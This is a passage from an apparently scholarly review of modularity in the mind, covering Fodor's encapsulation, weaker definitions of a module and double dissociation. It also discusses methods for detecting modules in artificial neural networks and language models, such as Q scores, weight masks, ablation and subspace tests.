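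The distinction helps with isotropy, Fodor's claim that any fact might turn out to be relevant, because a system that can look up only a few facts at a time can still have access to all of them. It helps less with the Quinean property, because you may not be able to judge from a small sample of your beliefs how much of the whole you would have to revise. Carruthers's best reply is probably that people don't judge this very well either.

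### Shorter lists of marks

In his 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*, Carruthers dropped shallow outputs, speed, innateness and encapsulation from Fodor's list of features because central systems were unlikely to have them. He still described a module as a separable system with its own function, usually domain specific, that runs automatically, depends on particular neural structures and keeps its internal steps hidden from the rest of the mind. He later also dropped domain specificity and automatic operation, and allowed modules to share neural parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that leaves only two requirements from Fodor's list, that a module can be damaged separately and that other systems can't inspect its workings.

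Some of these cuts follow from the aim of the project. In *Back to the Fodor-modules*, Beaulac (2014) explains that Fodor called modules fast compared with central systems. If central systems are modules too, there is nothing left to compare them with.

H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban went further in 2006 and treated modules simply as functionally specialised mechanisms. Evolutionary psychologists ask what problems our ancestors regularly faced, such as recognising kin or catching people who took a benefit without paying for it, and then look for mechanisms that evolved to solve them. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much what other information a mechanism can use. Elsa Ermer, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby wrote in 2007 that Fodor's concept was "neither useful nor important for evolutionary psychologists".

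Barrett and Kurzban's definition is weaker than Carruthers's because it requires only that modules be specialised. Carruthers requires them to be separable, meaning that one can be lost without harming the others. A heart, for example, is specialised for pumping blood but isn't separable, because every other organ fails without it.

### Whether unencapsulated modules explain dissociations

One of the main reasons for believing in modules is that mental abilities can break down separately. Some patients can't recognise faces but have no trouble with other objects, and others reportedly have the reverse problem. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Many infer that the brain has one module for faces and another for objects, and that each group of patients has damage to a different one.

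Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, argue that double dissociations are much weaker evidence for separate modules if modules aren't encapsulated. Suppose the face module regularly needs information from one memory system and the object module from another. Damage to the first memory system could leave one patient unable to recognise faces, and damage to the second could leave another unable to recognise objects. The result would look the same as if the modules themselves were damaged, even though both were intact.

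This is a good objection, but dissociations would still be evidence that face recognition and object recognition each need something the other doesn't. They wouldn't show that what face recognition needs is a module for faces. Encapsulation greatly reduces the number of other systems whose damage could explain the deficit, but it doesn't remove the problem completely, because damage to whatever supplies an encapsulated module with its input can also stop the module working.

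Stokes and Bergeron think it would also be a mistake to require modules to be encapsulated again, because they don't believe that vision is encapsulated. They rely partly on an experiment on race and skin tone that Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji published in 2006. Subjects adjusted a grey patch until it matched the brightness of a face on the same screen. One face was a blend that people found racially ambiguous. On a scale of 256 levels, subjects made the patch 0.465 levels darker than this face when the experimenters labelled it "Black", and 15.95 levels lighter when they labelled it "White".

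Stokes and Bergeron doubt that the mismatch was an error of memory or judgement, since the face and the patch were both in view. If it was only an error of judgement, subjects must have seen that the patch was lighter than the face and still reported a match. However, the two conditions differed in more than the label. One group had seen the ambiguous face introduced beside a clearly white face, and the other had seen it introduced beside a clearly black one. The result may well be an effect of belief on vision, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute over such effects.

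Stokes and Bergeron present a dilemma. If modules are encapsulated, even vision may not be modular, and if they aren't, they no longer explain the dissociations that led people to believe in them. They suggest replacing modules with functionally independent systems, which they would identify by how they work rather than by what people use them for.

### Whether the weaker notion says enough

Beaulac makes a different complaint, using an analogy from chemistry. You know much more about a substance if you learn that it is oxygen than if you learn only that it is a non-metal. Similarly, you can expect a Fodor module to be fast, automatic and hard to influence, but if you know only that a system has a function, you know almost nothing about how it works. Beaulac would keep Fodor's notion for the systems it fits and use other terms for the rest.

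Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, objects to how Carruthers chose his list of marks. Wilson accepts that Carruthers had good reason to remove shallow outputs, which are incompatible with modules for high-level thought. But Carruthers removed other marks merely because some central systems might lack them. The same reasoning could eliminate every mark, until "module" meant little more than "part". Wilson compares the result to Claytons, a non-alcoholic drink advertised in Australia with the slogan he uses as his title.

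Carruthers could reply in two ways. The first is to say that his proposals about the mind matter more than the word for them. That is true, but Wilson points out that Carruthers's book defends massive modularity, so he needs to say what modularity is. The second reply is better. Carruthers argues that the claim that the mind is modular could be false even in the loose sense. For example, your memory of your own past might have a function without being something you could lose while keeping the rest of your mind.

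The weaker notion still rules something out, at least if modules have to be separable. However, it is harder to test than Fodor's. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which looks like evidence for a general mechanism and against specialised ones. But Carruthers allows modules to share parts, so he can attribute the correlation to those parts. A defender of Fodor's modules would find it much harder to give that reply.

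Wilson notes that when Dan Sperber and Leda Cosmides first proposed modules for concepts and for social exchange, they had something close to Fodor's notion in mind, including encapsulation. Using the word "module" for the weaker notion as well also risks some confusion, because evidence for specialised parts can easily seem to support those stronger claims.

### Whether the two sides are talking about the same thing

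David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the debate over massive modularity rests on a confusion between two levels of description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their view, defenders of massive modularity describe the mind at a functional level, where a module is any mechanism with a specialised function. Their opponents describe it at an intentional level, where the mind contains a central agent with beliefs and aims, and a module is a part that operates outside the agent's influence. Pietraszewski and Wertz think that encapsulation makes sense only at the intentional level, because it means independence from a central agent. If they are right, one side can say that everything in the mind is modular and the other can deny it without any real disagreement.

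Jonathan Egeland replied in 2024 that this misdescribes both sides. Most defenders of massive modularity, he says, require modules to be domain specific as well as specialised. Some of their opponents also treat domain specificity, rather than encapsulation, as the main test. These defenders and opponents do disagree about how much of the mind consists of mechanisms that each deal with only one subject matter.

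Egeland's reply seems right as far as it goes, but what Pietraszewski and Wertz say about encapsulation is also open to question. Encapsulation restricts the flow of information, and a mechanism can be encapsulated whether or not anyone describes it as part of an agent. If a calculator app can't read the contacts on your phone, it would be odd to say that this depends on the phone having a central agent. Their point may hold for cognitive impenetrability, which does refer to beliefs and desires. Still, Pietraszewski and Wertz identify a real difference between Fodor's view and that of Barrett and Kurzban, who could agree with him about every mechanism in the mind but disagree about how many modules it has.

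### Domain specificity without a ban on outside information

A recent attempt to answer Fodor concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny argued in 2000 that no encapsulated system could have this ability. Their example was readers of detective stories, who use improbable information from anywhere to decide whether a character is lying. Carruthers answered that the system for understanding minds can query other systems, and that much detective work concerns physical evidence, such as footprints and fingerprints, rather than minds.

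Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, try to show in working software how such a system could be built. They compare a theory of mind to a programming language made for one kind of task. SQL, for example, is a language for searching databases. It can find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats near a station, although nothing in SQL is about flats or stations. The programmer supplies the facts about them, and SQL provides efficient ways to sort and filter those facts.

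Their counterpart for theory of mind is a language called memo, in which programmers describe people with words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". An earlier computer model inferred a hungry student's beliefs and preferences from her route around a campus as she looked for a food truck, and its answers matched people's judgements well. But its code mixed general principles about minds with facts about walls and parking spots, so nobody could say where the theory of mind ended. In the new version, ordinary code describes the campus. The general principles, such as how people revise their beliefs and choose between actions, are built into memo's *compiler*, the program that turns memo code into something a computer can run. The compiler works unchanged for every other situation.

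The language memo can also use another specialised system. In a well-known experiment, infants saw a figure jump on its way to a target while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. Chandra and colleagues modelled how an adult would interpret the scene by linking memo to a physics simulator, built by a team that had never communicated with memo's developers. The simulator calculates where each movement would take the figure, and the memo program includes the assumption that the figure wouldn't make the effort of jumping without a reason. The combined result is that there is probably a wall behind the screen.

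Chandra and colleagues describe the compiler as encapsulated, but they mean wide-scope encapsulation. The compiler calls on the physics simulator while it works, so it isn't encapsulated in Fodor's sense. It is domain-specific, though, and they give practical reasons for wanting that. Nobody has to rewrite the principles of belief and choice for each problem, which saves work and prevents mistakes. Engineers can also improve the compiler's internals without disturbing the programs that use it, because those programs can't access them. This last benefit comes from limited central access, which doesn't require encapsulation.

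It is harder to explain how a mind would pick out the right facts to supply. Fodor raised a related problem in 2000, arguing that a mind made only of specialised systems would need some general mechanism to send each problem to the right system. Barrett answered that no such mechanism is necessary, because systems could put their results in a shared workspace, where each system takes up whatever fits it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules.

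Chandra and colleagues use a general mechanism instead. In their prototype, a large language model reads a problem, recalls relevant facts and decides whether to write a program in memo. In one problem, Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The language model lists the campuses and estimates how well driving, taking the train or flying would suit each one. The memo program then infers that Travis probably doesn't think his friend is at Irvine, which is close enough to drive to. When the researchers asked only whether Dartmouth or Yale was a faster drive from Boston, the language model wrote ordinary code without memo.

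A few worked examples can show that such a design is possible, but they aren't evidence that people's minds have it. The prototype also leaves the isotropic part of the job to the language model, which can draw on anything it has learned and isn't specialised for any subject. Fodor could accept most of this, though he would be surprised to find a specialised system for thinking about other people. The facts that system needs still come from a general system of the kind he thought nobody knew how to explain.

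## The weaker definition used for neural networks

Most researchers who look for modules in neural networks use a definition close to the one Carruthers ended up with, which requires separable parts but not encapsulation. But they disagree about what a part is and how to tell whether two parts are separable, so the same network can be modular by one definition and not by another.

### Densely connected groups

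The simplest definition takes no account of what the network does. A network has structural modularity if its units fall into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure is a score called Q, which comes from the physicist Mark Newman. To calculate it, you divide the units into groups and add up one term for each group:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside the group, and d is the number of link-ends attached to the group's units. A link inside the group adds two to d, and a link to another group adds one. The first term, L/m, is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second term, (d/2m)², is the share you would expect if every unit kept its number of links but the ends were reconnected at random.

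Suppose a network has two groups of five units. Every unit is linked to the other four in its group, which makes 10 internal links per group, and one link joins the two groups, so m is 21. For each group, L is 10 and d is 2 × 10 + 1 = 21. Each group therefore contributes 10/21 − (21/42)², or about 0.226, and Q is about 0.45. If 20 links joined the groups, Q would be zero. The highest possible Q for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, so 0.45 is close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups but only half the maximum of 0.9 for ten.

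Links in artificial networks usually run in one direction, so Béna and Goodman (2024) adapted Q for directed links in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*. If two equal groups have every possible internal link and a fraction p of the possible links between them, then Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). With 25 units per group and p = 0.08, there are 50 links between the groups in each direction, and Q is still about 0.43.

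A high Q does not guarantee encapsulation, because fifty links can carry a lot of information, and even a single link could carry the answer to a yes-or-no question. Of Fodor's marks, Q comes closest to fixed neural architecture, but the match is loose because Q does not measure what any group does. Béna and Goodman found that groups can score highly and still perform much the same function.

### Sets of weights

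Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead define a module by its function, as a set of weights responsible for a particular job. They chose weights over units because a unit may do little more than carry the results of several calculations, each of which uses different weights to send its results there.

Their method starts with a trained network whose weights are held fixed. Suppose it can add and multiply. The researchers attach a switch to every weight and train the switches on addition problems alone, with a penalty that pushes switches off unless they are needed for addition. The weights whose switches stay on are the addition module. A switch can only keep a weight or delete it, because switches that could rescale the weights might build a new adder instead of finding the existing one.

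Csordás and colleagues then look for two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for very different functions, and it *reuses* if it uses the same weights whenever the same function comes up. A network that computes both a × b and (c + d) × e could use one multiplier for both. The multiplier would get more training, and what it learned from one expression could apply to the other. They treat both properties as matters of degree, but they don't count a network as modular if it doesn't specialise at all.

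Two tests show how far the tasks are separable. Multiplication should fail if you keep only the addition weights, and it should still work if you delete only those weights. The second test works only when the two sets of weights don't overlap, so Csordás and colleagues also measure the shared weights as a fraction of all the weights in use and as a fraction of the smaller set. If addition used 100 weights, all of them among the 400 that multiplication used, the overlap would be 25% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

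This definition keeps characteristic breakdown and domain specificity, in the sense of the range of problems a part can solve. It also keeps a form of fixed neural architecture, since each function has a location among the weights. Reuse isn't one of Fodor's marks.

Neither test measures encapsulation. In the first, the addition weights still work after the researchers delete the rest of the network, but this shows only that they don't need information from it. They might still use that information when the rest of the network is there.

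### Four properties and three measurements

Béna and Goodman come closest to Fodor on paper. They take four properties of a module from his definition, as Tim Shallice and Richard Cooper refined it in 2011:

- It carries out only a sub-function of a more complex overall function.
- It is domain specific, so it responds to and operates on only certain types of input.
- It is separately modifiable, which means that damage to it doesn't affect how other modules work.
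- It is encapsulated, with restricted access to information outside its own state.

Separate modifiability roughly corresponds to Fodor's characteristic breakdown. Béna and Goodman point out that artificial networks let researchers investigate encapsulation, but they designed measurements only for the other three properties.

The network contains two groups of units and receives images of two handwritten digits. It has to name one of the digits, and which one depends on whether both are odd, both are even, or one is odd and the other even. To divide the work, each group could recognise one digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

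Béna and Goodman test for a sub-function by training a separate small network to read each digit from one group's outputs. They test separate modifiability by silencing a group and seeing which digit becomes harder to identify. They test domain specificity by comparing a group's activations on pairs of examples that share one digit. Each method gives every group a score for each digit, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one, and a group's specialisation is the difference between its two scores.

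Suppose, with made-up figures, that the small network can read the first digit from group 1 with 90% accuracy and the second with 30%, where guessing would give 10%. The scores are (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.89 and (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.22, so the specialisation is 0.67. Group 1 would count as fairly specialised even though it holds some information about the other group's digit. The score also doesn't measure whether group 1 uses that information.

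The comparison of activations is nearly a test of encapsulation. In one version of the network, each group sees only its own digit, so the other digit is outside information. The comparison shows how a group's activations change when one digit stays the same and the other varies. If they never changed, the other digit would have no influence. But differences in handwriting could also change them, so a middling score is hard to interpret. Béna and Goodman use the comparison only to measure specialisation.

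Their task is also an odd one for studying encapsulation, because when each group has its own output, the groups must exchange at least that one bit. A group might recognise its own digit without help and use the bit only to decide whether to answer. Only the recognition would then be encapsulated, so a single score for the whole group would be misleading.

### Double dissociation as a definition

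Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define modularity by double dissociation, which requires that ablating one part of the network impairs one function and spares another, and that ablating a second part does the reverse. Their definition is new in distinguishing three kinds of part. At the strictest level, each function has its own units. At the next, each function has its own subspace, and rotating the activation space is enough to separate the subspaces. At the loosest, the subspaces needn't be at right angles to each other.

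The two-unit layer described earlier shows why the level matters. Its activations were 5 and 10, and a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gave a reading of 11. Suppose function A uses that reading, and function B uses a second direction, at right angles to the first, with weights −0.8 and 0.6. B's reading is −0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 2. Zeroing the first unit disturbs both functions, changing A's reading from 11 to 8 and B's from 2 to 6. Ablating A's direction instead changes the activations to −1.6 and 1.2, which reduces A's reading to zero but leaves B's at 2. The two functions are therefore perfectly separable, even though both use both units.

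Saha and colleagues therefore think that many researchers have confused the claim that single units aren't specialised with the claim that the network isn't modular. That seems right, given their definition. However, they ablate subspaces only in small recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks. For vision and language models, they check which images or sentences lie close together in each subspace. This can show that a subspace represents, for example, a picture's artistic style rather than its subject. It doesn't show that ablating the subspace would remove one ability and leave the other intact, as their definition requires. They name such behavioural tests as a natural next step.

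The definition keeps two of Fodor's marks, characteristic breakdown and, to the extent that the lost abilities reveal it, domain specificity. Saha and colleagues cite Fodor for the general idea of specialised components, but their experiments don't test encapsulation. They set aside a third, residual subspace for whatever belongs to neither function, and report that it can contain information relevant to the tasks. If a function uses that information, its own subspace isn't self-contained.

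### Plaut's network

David Plaut showed in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) that double dissociation is an unreliable sign of modules, long before anyone used it to define modules in networks. He analysed a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with deep dyslexia may read "river" as "ocean", and they usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words correctly and 13% of abstract ones. The one known exception, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. The usual inference from these opposite patterns would be that the brain has separate components for concrete and abstract words.

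The network in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) learned to pronounce 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Activation passes from units for letters, through an intermediate layer, to 98 units for features of meaning, such as "made of metal" or "has duration". The meaning units also exchange activation with ten "clean-up" units, which pull a roughly correct set of features towards the exact meaning of a word the network has learned. The second half of the network turns the meaning into sounds. All 40 words use all of these layers, so the network has no separate component for concrete or abstract words.

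The only systematic difference between the concrete and abstract words is that the concrete ones have more features of meaning, 18.2 on average against 4.7. Plaut and Shallice chose these numbers because people find it easier to say things about a rope than about a role.

They then deleted connections at random, 50 times for each place and amount of damage. After losing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate layer, the network read 52.7% of concrete words and 25.4% of abstract ones. After losing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28.4% of concrete words and 42.7% of abstract ones. This happens because concrete words have many features, which support one another through the clean-up units, so the network can still read them when the signal from the letters is poor. Abstract words have few features and get less help from the clean-up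 units, so reading them depends more on the direct route.

This is good evidence that a double dissociation between two kinds of word doesn't require a part for each kind. But the network has two pathways that matter to different degrees for the two kinds of word, and someone could reasonably call those pathways modules. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks the only disagreement is over whether "module" is the right word, and suggests that everyone would be less confused if they stopped using it. If Saha and colleagues' definition covers partial impairments, Plaut's network may well be modular under that definition, even though Plaut offered its organisation as an alternative to modules.

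The dissociation is also incomplete. The undamaged network read every word correctly, but each lesion impaired its reading of both kinds of word. A definition that requires one function to be left intact would exclude this result.

Another possible weakness is the network's small size. Bullinaria warns that when a layer has few units, each unit can act almost as a module, and deleting a handful of connections can produce dissociations in any direction. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew larger. Plaut's network had only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up layer. But Bullinaria accepts that the features of meaning explain Plaut's result, and he doesn't attribute it to the network's size. He also reports his own double dissociation between common words with irregular forms and rare words with regular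 ones, in a network without modules.

Chance can produce the same pattern without any difference between pathways. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, trained a simpler network with two sets of units, one for word form and one for word meaning. They damaged connections at random in many copies of the network. Damage to the connections between form and meaning made some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units affected mainly concrete words, which they take as a sign of partial modularity. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in another network with a single mechanism, and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve.

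This is a more serious problem for research on patients than for research on networks. A neuropsychologist may have only one patient like CAV, whereas a network researcher can repeat a lesion a thousand times and average the results. Averaging removes the effect of chance, but it wouldn't have removed Plaut's result, because that result is itself an average.

The inference can also fail when a system is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal what its modules are.

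### A double dissociation without encapsulation

Even if a network has two distinct parts, each with its own job, and ablation separates them cleanly, one part could still depend on information in the other. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Part 1 classifies 1,000 photographs as showing either a dog or a wolf. Part 2 answers questions about where photographs were taken, and it currently stores the belief that this set comes from wolf country. In 960 of the photographs, the animal is clear enough that part 2 makes no difference to part 1's answer, and part 1 gets 930 of these right. In the other 40, the conflict trials, the animal looks slightly more like a dog, but part 2's belief favours "wolf". Part 1 answers "wolf" on all 40 and is right on 30. Altogether, part 1 is right on 960 of the 1,000 photographs, or 96%.

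If you remove part 2, the network can no longer answer questions about places. Part 1 still gets 930 of the ordinary photographs right, but it answers "dog" on all 40 conflict trials and is right on only 10 of them. Its total falls to 940, or 94%. If you remove part 1 instead, the network guesses between dogs and wolves and gets about 50% right, but it answers questions about places as well as before.

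Most researchers would count this as a double dissociation. Removing part 1 lowers performance on part 1's task by 46 percentage points, while removing part 2 lowers it by only two. Yet part 1 isn't encapsulated. If you leave both parts in place and change part 2's belief from wolf country to dog country, all 40 answers change from "wolf" to "dog", although the photographs are the same.

Accuracy hides this, partly because conflict trials are rare and partly because some of the changed answers are improvements. If exactly 20 of the 40 animals had been wolves, part 1 would have scored 95% with or without part 2. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that part 2 had no effect on the task, even though it determined one answer in 25.

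Encapsulation could be a matter of degree, and a part that ignores outside information 96% of the time is perhaps encapsulated enough. But the ablation scores don't measure that degree. They would be the same if part 2 had influenced far more of the answers, as long as the gains and losses balanced.

### The fixed-input test

Encapsulation therefore needs its own test. You hold the part's input fixed, change information stored outside the part, and check whether its output changes. If the part is encapsulated, its output stays the same. Fodor's argument from the Müller-Lyer illusion has the same form. The two lines are the fixed input, and the belief about their lengths is the outside information.

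Information that a part looks up while it works doesn't count as input, so the only input in the example is the photograph, not the message from part 2. The new information must also bear on the task, because changing an unrelated belief, such as one about the capital of Peru, would reveal little about part 1.

If the output doesn't change, the attempt to change the belief may have failed, which you can check by asking the network where the photographs come from. If the output does change, the tampering may simply have disrupted the network. To guard against this, you can replace part 2's activations with those it has when it really holds the other belief, instead of with zeros or random numbers, and see whether the answers move in the direction you would expect from the new belief.

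A finding of no effect also needs enough data to support it. Sternberg (2003) makes this point about experiments on people in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*. In one experiment, six people had to choose which hand to respond with and decide whether to respond at all. Making the choice of hand more awkward delayed that choice by 121 milliseconds but delayed the decision whether to respond by only about 3. Making the decision harder delayed it by 43 milliseconds and delayed the choice of hand by only 2.5. These results suggest two separate processes, but the margin of error on the 2.5-millisecond figure was wide enough that the true delay could have been as large as 15 milliseconds. Sternberg recommends deciding beforehand how small an effect must be to count as none.

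In the invented network, a researcher who tried 25 random photographs would have about a 36% chance of seeing no conflict trials. With 100 photographs, the chance falls below 2%. Deliberately choosing unclear photographs would be better still, because a part may use outside information only when its input is ambiguous.

Sternberg calls two processes modules if an experimenter can change each without changing the other. This is more general than separate modifiability in Béna and Goodman's list, because the change needn't be damage. The fixed-input test applies the same idea to one kind of change. The kind of change matters because slowing part 2 or making it less accurate at its own job might not affect part 1, even though part 1 uses beliefs stored in part 2.

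Networks are well suited to this test. People get tired and remember earlier trials, but you can reset a network and give it the same photograph again. You can also read the probabilities behind its final answer. If the probability for "wolf" rises from 0.20 to 0.30 when you change the belief, outside information has reached part 1, even though the network answers "dog" both times.

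## Searching trained networks for specialised parts

In most searches for modules in trained networks, researchers use ablation or record what information each part carries, instead of running a fixed-input test.

### Learned weight masks

Csordás and colleagues found their modules by training an on-off switch for every weight, one task at a time. Each switch has an adjustable number, l, that determines its probability of being on, which starts at 0.9. At each step, the computer sets every switch at random according to its probability, leaves out the weights that are off and measures the network's error on the task. It then adjusts each l slightly to reduce the error plus a penalty, which is a constant α times the sum of all the l's. Flipping a switch changes the error abruptly, so there is no gradient to follow, and the computer instead works out each adjustment as though a switch could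 be partly on. At the end, it keeps the weights whose switches have a probability above 0.5, and the list of these weights is the mask.

In the first experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, giving only the last two digits of each answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input told the network which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle, which suggests some specialisation, at least in the middle layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a simple layered network and asked it to multiply, it tended to add the numbers instead. In the same test, a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself over several time steps, tended to give invalid answers,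 so its two operations were probably more entangled.

The second experiment tested reuse. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. An engineer would build one adder and use it twice. The networks could have done the same, because the recurrent network had several time steps in which to compute one sum after the other, and the researchers gave the layered network one pair of numbers at a time. But the masks for the two sums had few weights in common. When the researchers deleted the recurrent network's weights for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. For the layered network, the figures were 20% and 94%. Both networks had essentially learned addition twice, using mostly separate sets of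 weights.

Deleting the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect, so this is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. A neuropsychologist who saw the same pattern in two patients might infer that the brain has separate modules for two different abilities. The networks had a separate part for each sum, but both parts did addition and differed in where their numbers came from.

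Csordás and colleagues think the networks reused so little because moving information around is hard to learn. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to deliver each pair of numbers to it in the same format and then send each answer to the right output. An ordinary network has no separate machinery for this, so the same weights both carry information and transform it. The networks seem to have trouble learning to deliver numbers in the same format by two different routes. In these experiments, weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation.

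An experiment with handwritten digits supports this explanation. The researchers created a series of tasks by shuffling the pixels of the images differently for each task. A network only has to undo the shuffle in its first layer, and can then recognise the digits with the same later layers. The researchers let the network relearn the first layer for each task and froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used. Even so, each new task mostly took unused weights in the later layers until those ran out. The network shared many more of the old weights when the researchers gave them a much higher starting probability of being kept than the unused ones (about 0.88 against 0.27), so it was capable of reuse, but ordinary training didn't lead to it.

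The researchers also used masks to find specialised weights in networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They trained a mask on nine of the classes, which removed the weights that only the tenth needed. Accuracy dropped significantly on the tenth class but little on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

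Training a mask might build a part instead of finding one. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used a similar method and noted that masks can pick out well-performing networks even from random, untrained weights. They found that masks did substantially better on trained networks, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The deletions in the two-sums experiment are stronger evidence. If the mask had assembled a new adder from spare weights, deleting those weights should have left the network's own adder working, but the recurrent network could no longer do the sum at all.

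### Groups with few links between them

Csordás and colleagues started with ordinary networks and looked for separate parts. Béna and Goodman instead built a network from two densely connected groups and checked whether the groups would specialise. In the basic version of their two-digit task, each group received only one digit and needed just one bit from the other, which seems ideal for dividing the work.

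Even so, the groups specialised only weakly when structural modularity was high. With 25 units in each group, all three measures stayed low when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. In the 2021 experiments, which used 100 units per group, two of the three measures did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction were present. The third, based on weight masks, began to rise earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4.

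This is probably because training rewards only correct answers. Nothing in training pushes a group that receives more than the one necessary bit to ignore the rest, and the networks did become more accurate as the researchers added links.

Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation is easy to mismeasure. One test is to retrain a group's output stage to name one digit and see how well it does. In the 2021 experiments, this gave excellent results even when the group's own weights were random and untrained, because its activations still contained most of the information in the image. Béna and Goodman therefore made each group send its output through only five units. These could indicate which digit the group had seen but carry little else about the image, so a good score was more likely to reflect the group's own processing.

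The later experiments show that several things besides a shortage of links encourage specialisation. If both groups see both images, group size matters most, and the groups begin to specialise when each is too small to recognise two digits by itself. They specialise less if the two digits are often the same, because one digit is then a good guide to the other. A shared output stage increases specialisation. With separate outputs, one group often makes all the decisions, so it needs information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the groups still divide the labour when one makes the decisions using information from the other, though their measures don't detect this.

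Specialisation also changed while the network was running. In densely linked networks, it collapsed as soon as the groups communicated. If the images were noisy, it kept falling, presumably because each new exchange carried useful information. When one digit appeared before the other, the group whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the visible one. It would therefore be misleading to say that a group has a particular function without saying when.

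Restricting the flow of information between two groups made them more specialised, which fits Fodor's view of modules as both encapsulated and specialised. These results aren't evidence of encapsulation, though, because even the most sparsely linked groups had to exchange one bit.

### Units that respond to language

Large language models have no obvious groups of this kind, so researchers have borrowed a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists identify candidate areas for a person's language network by finding those that respond more when the person reads sentences than when the person reads lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same two kinds of text, selected the units in each model whose activations best distinguished the two, and set those units to zero. This reduced the models' performance on language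 tasks more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units did.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies a similar method to particular points of grammar, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. For each point, the researchers selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to it. They then set those units to zero and tested whether the model could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Performance fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed random units.

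The difference is large enough to suggest that the selected units matter. But the models kept most of their performance, so these units can't be the only ones that handle grammar. The researchers also checked how consistently the same units responded to different sentences illustrating the same point of grammar. Greater consistency did not go with significantly larger ablation effects. A unit's reliable response to a construction is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that unit.

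*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a more serious objection to the language network result. A unit may never be near zero in normal use, so zeroing it can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. The risk is greatest for outlier units, whose activations are unusually large. If the comparison of sentences with non-words selected outliers, zeroing them could damage everything the model does, which would look like the loss of a language network.

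Comparing the selected units with random ones doesn't answer this objection, because a random sample would probably contain few outliers. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the method to reasoning about other people and to mathematics, and adds a comparison with the units that were least active during the task, which would include even fewer outliers. A better comparison would use units with equally large activations that don't distinguish sentences from non-words. Replacing each activation with its average value instead of zero would also help, since it would keep the network closer to its normal state.

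The effect of an ablation also depends on where in the model units are ablated. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units in the output of each layer, which in a transformer is the residual stream. Zeroing a unit there erases everything earlier layers have written to it. The 2026 study also ablated units inside the two steps that make up a layer, where ablating random ones reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But a small effect doesn't prove that a part is unimportant, because other parts of the network can sometimes compensate for its loss.

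A double dissociation also requires evidence that other abilities survive. This is hard to get from a text-only model, because even a problem in arithmetic or logic reaches it as language. If the model fails the problem after losing its language units, it may just be unable to process the question. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he did the research, Badr AlKhamissi suggested using a model that also accepts images. Researchers could remove its language units and test whether it could still identify objects or reason mathematically, which he treated as an open question.

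### Subspaces instead of units

All these experiments on language models look for specialised units. Saha and colleagues think this is often the wrong place to look, since two functions can share every unit and still depend on separate subspaces. Their method searches for such subspaces by transforming a layer's activations. If h is the activation vector and Q is a table of numbers, the transformed vector is

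z = Qh

The method divides z into one block for function A, a second for function B, and a third, the residual, for everything else. To ablate A, it sets the first block to zero, converts the result back into ordinary activations using the inverse of Q, and lets the network continue.

The test has one version for each of the three kinds of part in their definition, and the versions differ in what Q may do:

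- A *permutation* only changes the order of the units.
- An *orthogonal* map may also rotate the activation space.
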